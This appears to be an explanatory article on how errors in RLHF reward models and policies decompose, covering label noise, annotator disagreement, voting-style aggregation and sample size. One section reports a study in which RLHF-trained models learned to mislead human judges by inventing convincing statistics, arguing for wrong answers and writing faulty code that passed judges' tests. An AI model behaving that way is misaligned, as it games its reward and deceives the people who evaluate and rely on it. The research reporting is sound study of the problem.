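# Decomposing the errors of learned reward models and policies

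## Reward models, policies and the basic split of their error

In machine learning, a policy is a model that chooses outputs or actions. A large language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A reward model is a second model that scores those responses. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want. They ask people to judge sample responses, fit the reward model to the judgements, and then adjust the policy until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard stage in training chatbots.

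A reward model or a policy can be wrong for several reasons. The people judging responses may be careless or want different things, and there may be too few judgements to learn from. The reward model may lack the capacity to represent what people care about, or the policy may produce kinds of response that nobody judged. An error decomposition splits the total error into a sum of terms, each with its own cause, in the hope that a developer can tell whether to spend money on labels, a larger model or longer training. The classical decomposition comes from supervised learning theory and fits reward models well but policies only in part.

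### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate good responses that people have written. But writing ideal responses is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single right answer. Comparing two responses is much easier, so the developers show annotators a prompt with two candidate responses and ask which is better.

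One record from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, shows how little information each comparison contains. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record holds the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, with no score and no reason. The preferred response was more accurate, more cautious and longer, and a reward model has to learn from many such records which of these qualities people were rewarding.

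To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the $n$ recorded choices as likely as possible:

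$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice, developers build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. If they train only that new layer, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

The likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. The constant doesn't affect a policy's choice among responses to one prompt, since it shifts all their scores equally. But a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which prompt got the better response. The distance between a learned reward and the true one is also undefined until the constants are fixed, for instance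 by making the average score on every prompt zero.

Policy training then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the start of the process:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

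The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because they do not fully trust the reward model. Without it, as Liu and colleagues note, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

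Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy that solves the penalised problem satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is unknown but depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, where $c(x)$ cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards.

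### Splitting the excess risk

For a reward model, the natural loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The risk $R(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution of prompts, response pairs and choices. Nobody can compute that expectation, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample, over a model class $\mathcal F$, the set of functions that a given architecture and training setup can represent.

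In the 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how to separate the error due to a limited model class from the error due to a limited sample. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007) added a term for the error due to stopping training before it reaches the exact minimum. Their version uses four functions, listed below with invented losses for a reward model.

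| Function | What it is | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $f^*$ | the best predictor of any kind | 0.50 |
| $f_{\mathcal F}$ | the best predictor in the model class | 0.53 |
| $f_n$ | the exact minimiser of loss on the training data | 0.58 |
| $\tilde f_n$ | the model that training actually returned | 0.59 |

The excess risk is $R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*)$. Add and subtract $R(f_n)$ and $R(f_{\mathcal F})$, regroup, and the split follows:

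$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any loss and any model, including neural networks. Bottou and Bousquet average it over random draws of the training set. In the example, the excess of 0.09 is the sum of 0.03 approximation error, 0.05 estimation error and 0.01 optimisation error.

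The floor of 0.50 is the irreducible error. Suppose that on every pair 80% of annotators would choose one response and 20% the other. A model that predicted these probabilities exactly would still have an average loss of $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50$ per comparison, because the label depends on which annotator is drawn. Guessing at 50/50 gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A better model could therefore reduce a held-out loss of 0.59 by at most 0.09, even though 0.59 may look mediocre.

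The split helps in choosing a remedy. Longer training on the same data can remove about 0.01 of the error here. A richer model class can reduce the approximation error of 0.03, but it also leaves more functions to tell apart with the same sample, so the estimation error of 0.05 may grow. More comparisons reduce the estimation error. In the theory that Bottou and Bousquet review, excess error shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$. If the estimation error shrank at the same rate, four times as many comparisons would cut it to between 0.0125 and 0.025.

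The remedies also draw on the same limited resources. When data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, a developer may as well train to the exact minimum of the training loss. When computing time is the limit, optimising less precisely over more examples can give a lower test error. Bottou and Bousquet found that stochastic gradient descent, a poor optimiser by the usual standards, reaches a given test error faster than methods that minimise the training loss far more efficiently. They proved this by comparing upper bounds for models that are linear in their parameters and trained with convex losses. Fine-tuned language models are very different, so although the identity carries over to reward models, the rates may not.

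Approximation and estimation error can never be negative, since each compares a function with the best one in a set that contains it. Optimisation error can be negative, because the exact minimiser $f_n$ is only the best fit to the sample, and stopping early sometimes gives a function with lower risk. A shortage of parameters is not the only source of approximation error. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function of any size can reproduce their choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, $f^*$ is the best predictor of what annotators choose, which need not be what the designers want, so if annotators reliably prefer flattery, even a reward model with no excess risk will reward it.

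A developer can directly measure only the last of the four losses in the table, using held-out comparisons. The other three require inference or extra experiments.

### Bias and variance are a different split

Many textbooks and papers treat approximation and estimation error as other names for bias and variance. For example, von Luxburg and Schölkopf write in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that statisticians call estimation error the variance and approximation error the bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), however, calls the two pairs qualitatively similar but not the same. Brown and Ali's *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (2024) works out exactly how they differ.

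Bias and variance require an average over training sets. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training a model on each, and combining all of the models into one central model. For squared loss the central model is the plain average of the predictions. For a Bradley–Terry reward model under log loss it turns out to be the average of the rewards. Bias is the excess risk of the central model. Variance is the extra risk, on average, of a single trained model over the central one. (Averaging over repeated runs on one dataset, or over repeated samples from one policy, gives yet other quantities.) Brown and Ali then prove, for a broad family of losses that includes squared and log loss, that

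$$\text{bias} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation bias},$$
$$\text{variance} = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. Its "estimation bias" part is the risk of the central model minus the risk of the best model in the class. This can be negative because the central model may lie outside the class.

Their illustration uses regression stumps, models that predict one value below a threshold and another above it. One stump predicts 6.1 below $x=1.6$ and 9 above, and another predicts 7 below $x=2.1$ and 9.8 above. The average of the two takes three values as $x$ increases (6.55, 8 and 9.4). A single stump can take only two values, and the average fits the data better than any stump.

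Bias can understate the error due to the architecture, so relying on it for diagnosis can mislead. Suppose the 0.05 of estimation error in the reward-model example consists of an estimation bias of −0.02 and an estimation variance of 0.07. The bias is then 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 and the variance is 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.08. A developer who judged the architecture by the bias would conclude that it is nearly adequate, although it accounts for 0.03 of the error. Brown and Ali observed this effect with regression trees on synthetic data, where the bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 while the approximation error stayed above zero.

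In some settings the confusion is harmless. For ordinary least squares, the two splits give the same values. For logistic regression, Brown and Ali show that estimation bias cannot be negative, and this result covers a reward model in which only a linear last layer is trained. Averaging several such models gives another model of the same kind. If the whole network is trained, estimation bias could be negative.

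Error can also be divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, according to whether more knowledge would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the randomness of the labels aleatoric and everything that stems from ignorance of the best predictor epistemic, so the floor of 0.50 is aleatoric and the excess is epistemic. (Confusingly, their "approximation uncertainty" corresponds to estimation error, and their "model uncertainty" to approximation error.) The boundary depends on the model's inputs. If the reward model is given the annotator's identity, some of the 80/20 disagreement may become predictable. Estimates of the two quantities are less reliable than the definitions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of networks on synthetic data and found a region with almost no true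 noise where the networks fitted badly. The ensemble reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, the reverse of the truth. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same problem when the model class is too narrow. The members of a typical ensemble share the approximation error, so it is mistaken for noise.

### From prediction error to regret

Everything so far concerns how well a model predicts choices. The designers care about what the policy does, and the measure for that is regret. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, the score the designers would want a response to get. The value of a policy is the true reward it earns on average, and its regret is the value it gives up against the best available policy $\pi^*$:

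$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{Regret}(\pi) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi).$$

The "best available" policy can mean the best policy of any kind or the best one within the policy class. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) uses the first meaning, so whatever the policy class cannot express counts as approximation error. Under the second meaning, that term disappears and the measured regret is smaller. The decomposition works by adding and subtracting policy values, just as it does with losses.

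A low prediction error does not guarantee a low regret. For example, one prompt might have 1,000 possible responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 of them perfectly, including the best one at 1, but gives the remaining response a score of 1.1 when its true reward is 0. Over responses drawn at random, the mean squared error is 0.0012, and the model ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But a policy that always picks the top score picks the response with no reward, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. This happens because prediction error averages over the responses in the data, while regret depends on the responses the policy produces, and training pushes the policy towards high scores whether or not they are accurate.

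Conversely, large errors in a reward model can cause no regret. The proof in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that a policy which picks the top-scoring action incurs regret only where that action differs from the best one. If the best action's true reward exceeds the next best by some margin, and every score is off by less than half that margin, the policy still picks the best action. Halving every score also leaves its choices unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$.

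Real policies climb towards the top score by gradient steps instead of reaching it at once, which further weakens the link between a reward model's accuracy and the true reward its policy earns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy levels, a reward model at the first level can raise true reward far more slowly than one at the second, even if the first is more accurate. The slower model gives the starting policy's responses scores that are too similar, so the gradient is small.

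Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score can help training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1, and the policy starts out more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best. A policy trained on the exact reward shifts its probability to the mediocre response and stalls, because each response's effect on the policy scales with how often the policy already produces it. A policy trained on a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 moves directly to the best one, and so has lower regret after the same amount of training. Their theorem shows that such helpful errors exist, but it covers only a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients, and doesn't establish how common these errors are in practice.

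Shang and colleagues also ran the comparison on language models. They trained four small models, of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. This was the case even for accuracy measures they had designed to ignore harmless mistakes. (They use "regret" for a different quantity, the gain lost by picking the most accurate reward model instead of the most useful one.) The evidence is somewhat weaker because the stand-in is itself a learned model, though they report similar trends with another stand-in and with a GPT model as judge.

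Error can enter this process at every step. Annotators' labels may differ from what the designers want. The reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons, so its scores are partly uncertain, and this matters most once the policy produces responses unlike the ones people compared. Optimisation then favours responses with high scores, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. Policy training adds further error because it relies on samples and may stop before it reaches the best policy for the learned reward. Policies trained on demonstrations or logs of past decisions can do without a reward model, but they are subject to similar problems. The finished policy may fail in the same way on every run or in a different way each time, and a developer who sees only the failures has to infer the cause.

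## Errors that come from the labels

When an annotator marks the worse of two responses as better, the cause may be a slip, a mistake that most people would make, or a difference in taste. Each affects the fitted reward differently, though all three are commonly called "label noise". Having annotators label the same pairs again would partly distinguish them. A slip is random, so the same annotator will often choose differently the second time. Annotators with different tastes will disagree with each other, but each will choose consistently. When annotators share a mistake, such as trusting an answer because it quotes statistics, they agree with each other, so repeated labelling doesn't reveal the mistake.

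In the excess-risk split, labelers' random slips raise the irreducible error. Mistakes that labelers share move the best predictor $f^*$ away from what the designers want. Differences in taste among labelers violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that all the choices come from a single reward function.

### Random noise

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define two forms of random noise. In mislabelled data, every label flips with the same probability $\epsilon$. In uncertain data, the annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*/\omega)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the gap in true reward and a larger $\omega$ means less certainty. For a gap of 2, the better response wins 88% of the time at $\omega=1$ and 62% at $\omega=4$. This uncertainty divides every reward by $\omega$, which leaves the ranking unchanged.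 Constant flips also preserve the ranking if $\epsilon$ is below one half, but they cap the win rates, so if 10% of labels flip, no response can win more than 90% of its comparisons.

The trouble starts when some examples are noisier than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, analyse this case for ratings of single responses. Let $x$ be a prompt with its response, and let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the recorded rating differs from the true one. If a developer trains on the ratings as they come, the expected loss is

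$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{naive}}] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{noise}}(x)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the true rating and $L_{\text{noise}}$ the average loss against wrong ones. A later paper with the same lead author, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), treats ratings that are simply good or bad. It allows a good response to receive a bad label at one rate, $\mu(x)$, and a bad response to receive a good label at another, $\nu(x)$. With $\rho$ standing for whichever rate applies, the expected loss becomes

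$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{naive}}] = \mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{clean}}] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(x)\,(\ell_{\text{noisy}} - \ell_{\text{clean}})\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{noisy}}$ is the loss against the opposite label. The last term is the gap between what training minimises and what it ought to minimise. It changes with the model, because growing confidence in the truth lowers $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ and raises $\ell_{\text{noisy}}$.

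If the labels for a good response are flipped at rate $\rho$ and the model assigns probability $p$ to the response being good, the expected log loss is $-(1-\rho)\ln p - \rho\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1-\rho$. If the flip rate is 10% for one kind of response and 40% for another, the model learns 0.9 for good responses of the first kind and 0.6 for equally good responses of the second. As log-odds, these are scores of 2.2 and 0.4, so a policy trained on the scores will favour the kind of response that is easier to judge. With a flip rate of 60%, the model learns 0.4 and rates the good response as bad.

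Wrong labels dominate the average gradient only where the flip rate $\rho$ is above one half, although both papers claim that they dominate wherever it is high. Below one half, the average gradient still pushes an undecided model towards the right verdict, but more weakly than it would with clean labels. However, a large network usually trains on one recorded label per example, not an average over many. If it trains long enough to fit every label, it also reproduces the wrong ones, which are most common where $\rho$ is high.

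A developer who knew the flip rates could undo the damage. *CleanRM* replaces the loss on a "good" label with

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1) - \mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

and makes the mirror-image change for a "bad" label. Averaged over the noise, the new loss equals the clean loss. When both flip rates are 10%, the weights on $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are a mild 1.125 and −0.125. At 45% they are 5.5 and −4.5, so individual labels swing the total violently, and the correction has exchanged bias for variance. The flip rates are also hard to come by. A response that 40% of raters approve could be a good one with a flip rate of 60% or a bad one with a flip rate of 40%, and the noisy labels alone can't settle which. The method therefore needs a small set of clean labels, from experts or from repeated annotation, and repeated annotation gives clean labels only if the errors are random.

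Estimates of label noise in real datasets vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels in conflict with a trained model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The large figures probably overstate the rate of labeling mistakes, because a flag can also result from a difference in taste or a weakness in the tool's own model. HH-RLHF also records comparisons, while the analysis concerns ratings of single responses, so the better of two bad responses looks mislabeled when it is judged alone.

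In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of label noise by deliberately adding it. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose annotators grade each comparison on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their training loss includes the boundaries between levels as learned parameters. In one set of runs, they moved a share of the labels up or down by one level, with equal probability. In another, they replaced the same share with levels drawn uniformly at random. They then tested each model on the clean labels of two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, where a score of 0.5 is roughly chance.

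| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

The one-level shift that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic" moves labels up as often as down. It also cannot reverse a preference, since a +1 becomes 0 or +2. The experiment shows that the model tolerates imprecise grading, but it does not support their conclusion that the method absorbs systematic bias, because it did not test annotators who all err in the same direction.

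Random replacement is the harsher test, but corrupting 25% of the labels this way reverses only about 11% of the preferences, because a random level contradicts the original preference three times in seven. The main text describes accuracy at 25% corruption as matching the clean baseline. That holds on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.804. The drop may be partly chance, because under shifted labels the score rose from 0.808 to 0.846 as corruption increased from 75% to 100%. The decline at higher levels of random noise is too large and too steady to be explained by chance.

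Im and Li's theory accounts for this tolerance. They model preferred and rejected examples as two clusters and bound the error after a limited number of training steps. If the clusters are well separated, the error on clean data stays near zero until the flip rate comes within a margin of one half. This margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for $N$ examples, so it is about eight times smaller with 100,000 examples than with 1,000. When the clusters overlap, the margin is wider and the same noise increases the error more. The benchmark results fit this pattern. With 75% of labels randomised, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 0.897 to 0.743. On its hard chat questions, where the two responses are difficult to tell apart, accuracy fell from 0.728 to 0.548, which is close to guessing.

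### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Random disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. When annotators split 80/20 on every pair, as in the earlier example of irreducible error, a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a new label only 80% of the time. A model that picks that favourite on 90% of pairs will score $0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 74\%$. Ten more mistakes per hundred pairs therefore lower the measured accuracy by only six points.

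A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree, so that rate is not the ceiling. Here, two annotators agree on only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, but a model can reach 80%. The same agreement rate can also correspond to different ceilings. If two annotators agree 75% of the time, the ceiling is 85% when every pair is equally contentious, and 75% when annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A developer needs several labels per pair to know which case applies.

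The ceiling also provides a check on noise estimates. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were random flips spread evenly over the data, no model could match more than 61% of held-out labels. But Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a reward model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and it matched 72.6% of held-out labels. Either the other half is far noisier or many of the flagged labels are not random flips.

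Collecting more labels per pair raises the maximum accuracy a model can score, because independent labeling errors tend to cancel. In the 80/20 example, the majority of five annotators prefers the more popular response 94% of the time, and the model that is right on 90% of pairs then scores 85%.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Shared mistakes don't cancel, and there is direct evidence that they can outweigh independent ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge whether programs were correct. The judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. If the judges had erred independently, the correlation between their judgements would have been about $0.49^2 = 0.24$, so most of their agreement came from something other than correctness. In a pilot study, people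 tested the programs on a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average, which suggests that they agreed because they missed the same bugs.

Wen and colleagues studied what RLHF does when the people supplying feedback have such blind spots. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained this model in two separate runs. One used a reward model fitted to general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other used a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments. The second task was programming. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitates how people check code.

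They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
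|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, reports the ChatbotArena result as a 9.4-point gain in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness. The 9.4 matches Wen and colleagues' own account, but they describe correctness as barely increasing. With 250 questions, a 1.8-point fall would be within sampling error, so the safe reading is that correctness did not improve. After training on judgements of arguments, the judges did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

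Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Judges were at least as careful when they assessed the trained models' programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people did not drive the result. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training method. The models trained on the original reward had learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

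The study used small models and time-limited judges. The blind spot in its programming reward was built in rather than learned from people, so the results on questions are better evidence about human labels. Those results are more striking because the people who judged the arguments had no time limit.

More labels of the same kind can't remove an error like this. Suppose annotators approve a correct but plain answer 70% of the time and a wrong but persuasive one 80% of the time. With 100 labels for each answer, the standard error of each approval rate is four or five percentage points, so it is somewhat uncertain which answer has the higher rate. With 10,000 labels each, the standard error is under half a point, and the reward model can reliably learn to score the wrong answer higher. Majority voting makes the error worse. If each judge independently had a 70.2% chance of accepting any given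 wrong answer, the rate in the ChatbotArena case after training, a majority of five would accept 84% of wrong answers. Held-out comparisons won't expose the error, because the same people label them. A different source of labels helps, such as experts with more time or tests that the annotators would not have thought of.

### When people want different things

A reward model can go wrong even when every annotator reports their preference accurately. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and the instructions they were following. When labels depend on hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model still gives each response a single reward, which has to combine the different preferences.

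Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college, where 80% of users come from high-income families. The question is whether the assistant should mention the Pell Grant, American federal aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student, whose time it wastes. Its average value is $0.2\times10 - 0.8\times1 = 1.2$, so the assistant should include it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, and the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The labels would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to a low-income student, because comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no algorithm can always recover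 the ranking by average utility. Graded labels like those in HelpSteer2 would capture some of the strength of each preference, provided that different people mean similar things by "much better".

With more than two responses, the fitted reward doesn't simply follow the majority. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives

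$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The left side adds up the response's actual win rates against the others, and the right side adds up the win rates the model predicts. Since the right side increases with $\hat r(a)$, the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. Ranking candidates by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

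Suppose 60% of annotators like brevity and rank three answers, from best to worst, as short, medium, long. The other 40% want detail and rank them medium, long, short.

| Response | Wins against short | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.62 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −0.93 |

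The short answer beats each of the others head to head, so it is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to pick such a winner, and it does fail here. The fitted model predicts that the medium answer beats the short one 58% of the time, but the real figure is 40%. The long answer causes this error, though nobody ranks it first. Without it, the short answer's reward would be 0.41 higher than the medium answer's. The difference in reward between two responses therefore depends on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons.

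The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If those who like brevity claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the totals would become 1.2 for short, 0.8 for medium and 1.0 for long, and their favourite would win.

It is debatable whether the medium answer is the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank the short answer last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all responses. This underweights strong feelings, which hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome. Hidden context can also be harmless. If individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every response, independently and without odd gaps in the distribution, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. As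 with random flips, the damage comes from variation that affects some responses more than others.

The correspondence with voting is looser in practice. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce endless variations on a response, and the model changes while developers collect comparisons. A real reward model also can't set each response's score independently, so its limited model class adds a separate error.

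An experiment on HH-RLHF shows the effect of pooling labels made under different criteria. Annotators labelled half of the dataset for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves does not receive the criterion as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so in 52.4% of cases, the pooled model in 25.1%, and a model trained only on the harmlessness labels in 3.7%, though the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

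Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. From these ranges they compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. In one version it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the pooled data, so the method detected the missing criterion without access to it. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 20.3% in this version and to 13.4% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most two points. The gain came entirely from using the bottom of the range, because with average scores both versions did worse than the standard pooled model. Their framework also counts random slips as hidden context, so a low $r^2$ could reflect either carelessness or a real difference in values. The method can't detect a mistake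 that all annotators share, because it produces no spread in the scores.

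## Errors that come from finite preference data

A reward model would have estimation error even if all annotators labeled honestly and wanted the same thing, because it learns from a limited sample. More comparisons reduce this error, but unevenly. A developer can collect 100,000 comparisons and still learn almost nothing about how much annotators value a quality that rarely differed between the two responses in a pair.

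### The linear case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed reward models in which training adjusts only the last layer. A pretrained network turns each prompt and response into a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. They assume that the true reward has this form too, with weights $\theta^*$, so there is no approximation error, and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

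$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

Here $z_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The small number $\lambda$ can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction. Otherwise, it can shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

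With $\lambda=0$, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The factor $\gamma$ equals $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, where $g$ is the largest reward gap that the assumptions allow. The lemma as printed uses half of that gap, but the proof requires the full gap. For a largest gap of 2, $\gamma$ is 0.105, and for a gap of 6 it is 0.0025, which makes the bound about 40 times looser. When one response wins nearly every time, the choices carry little information about whether the gap is 6 or 7.

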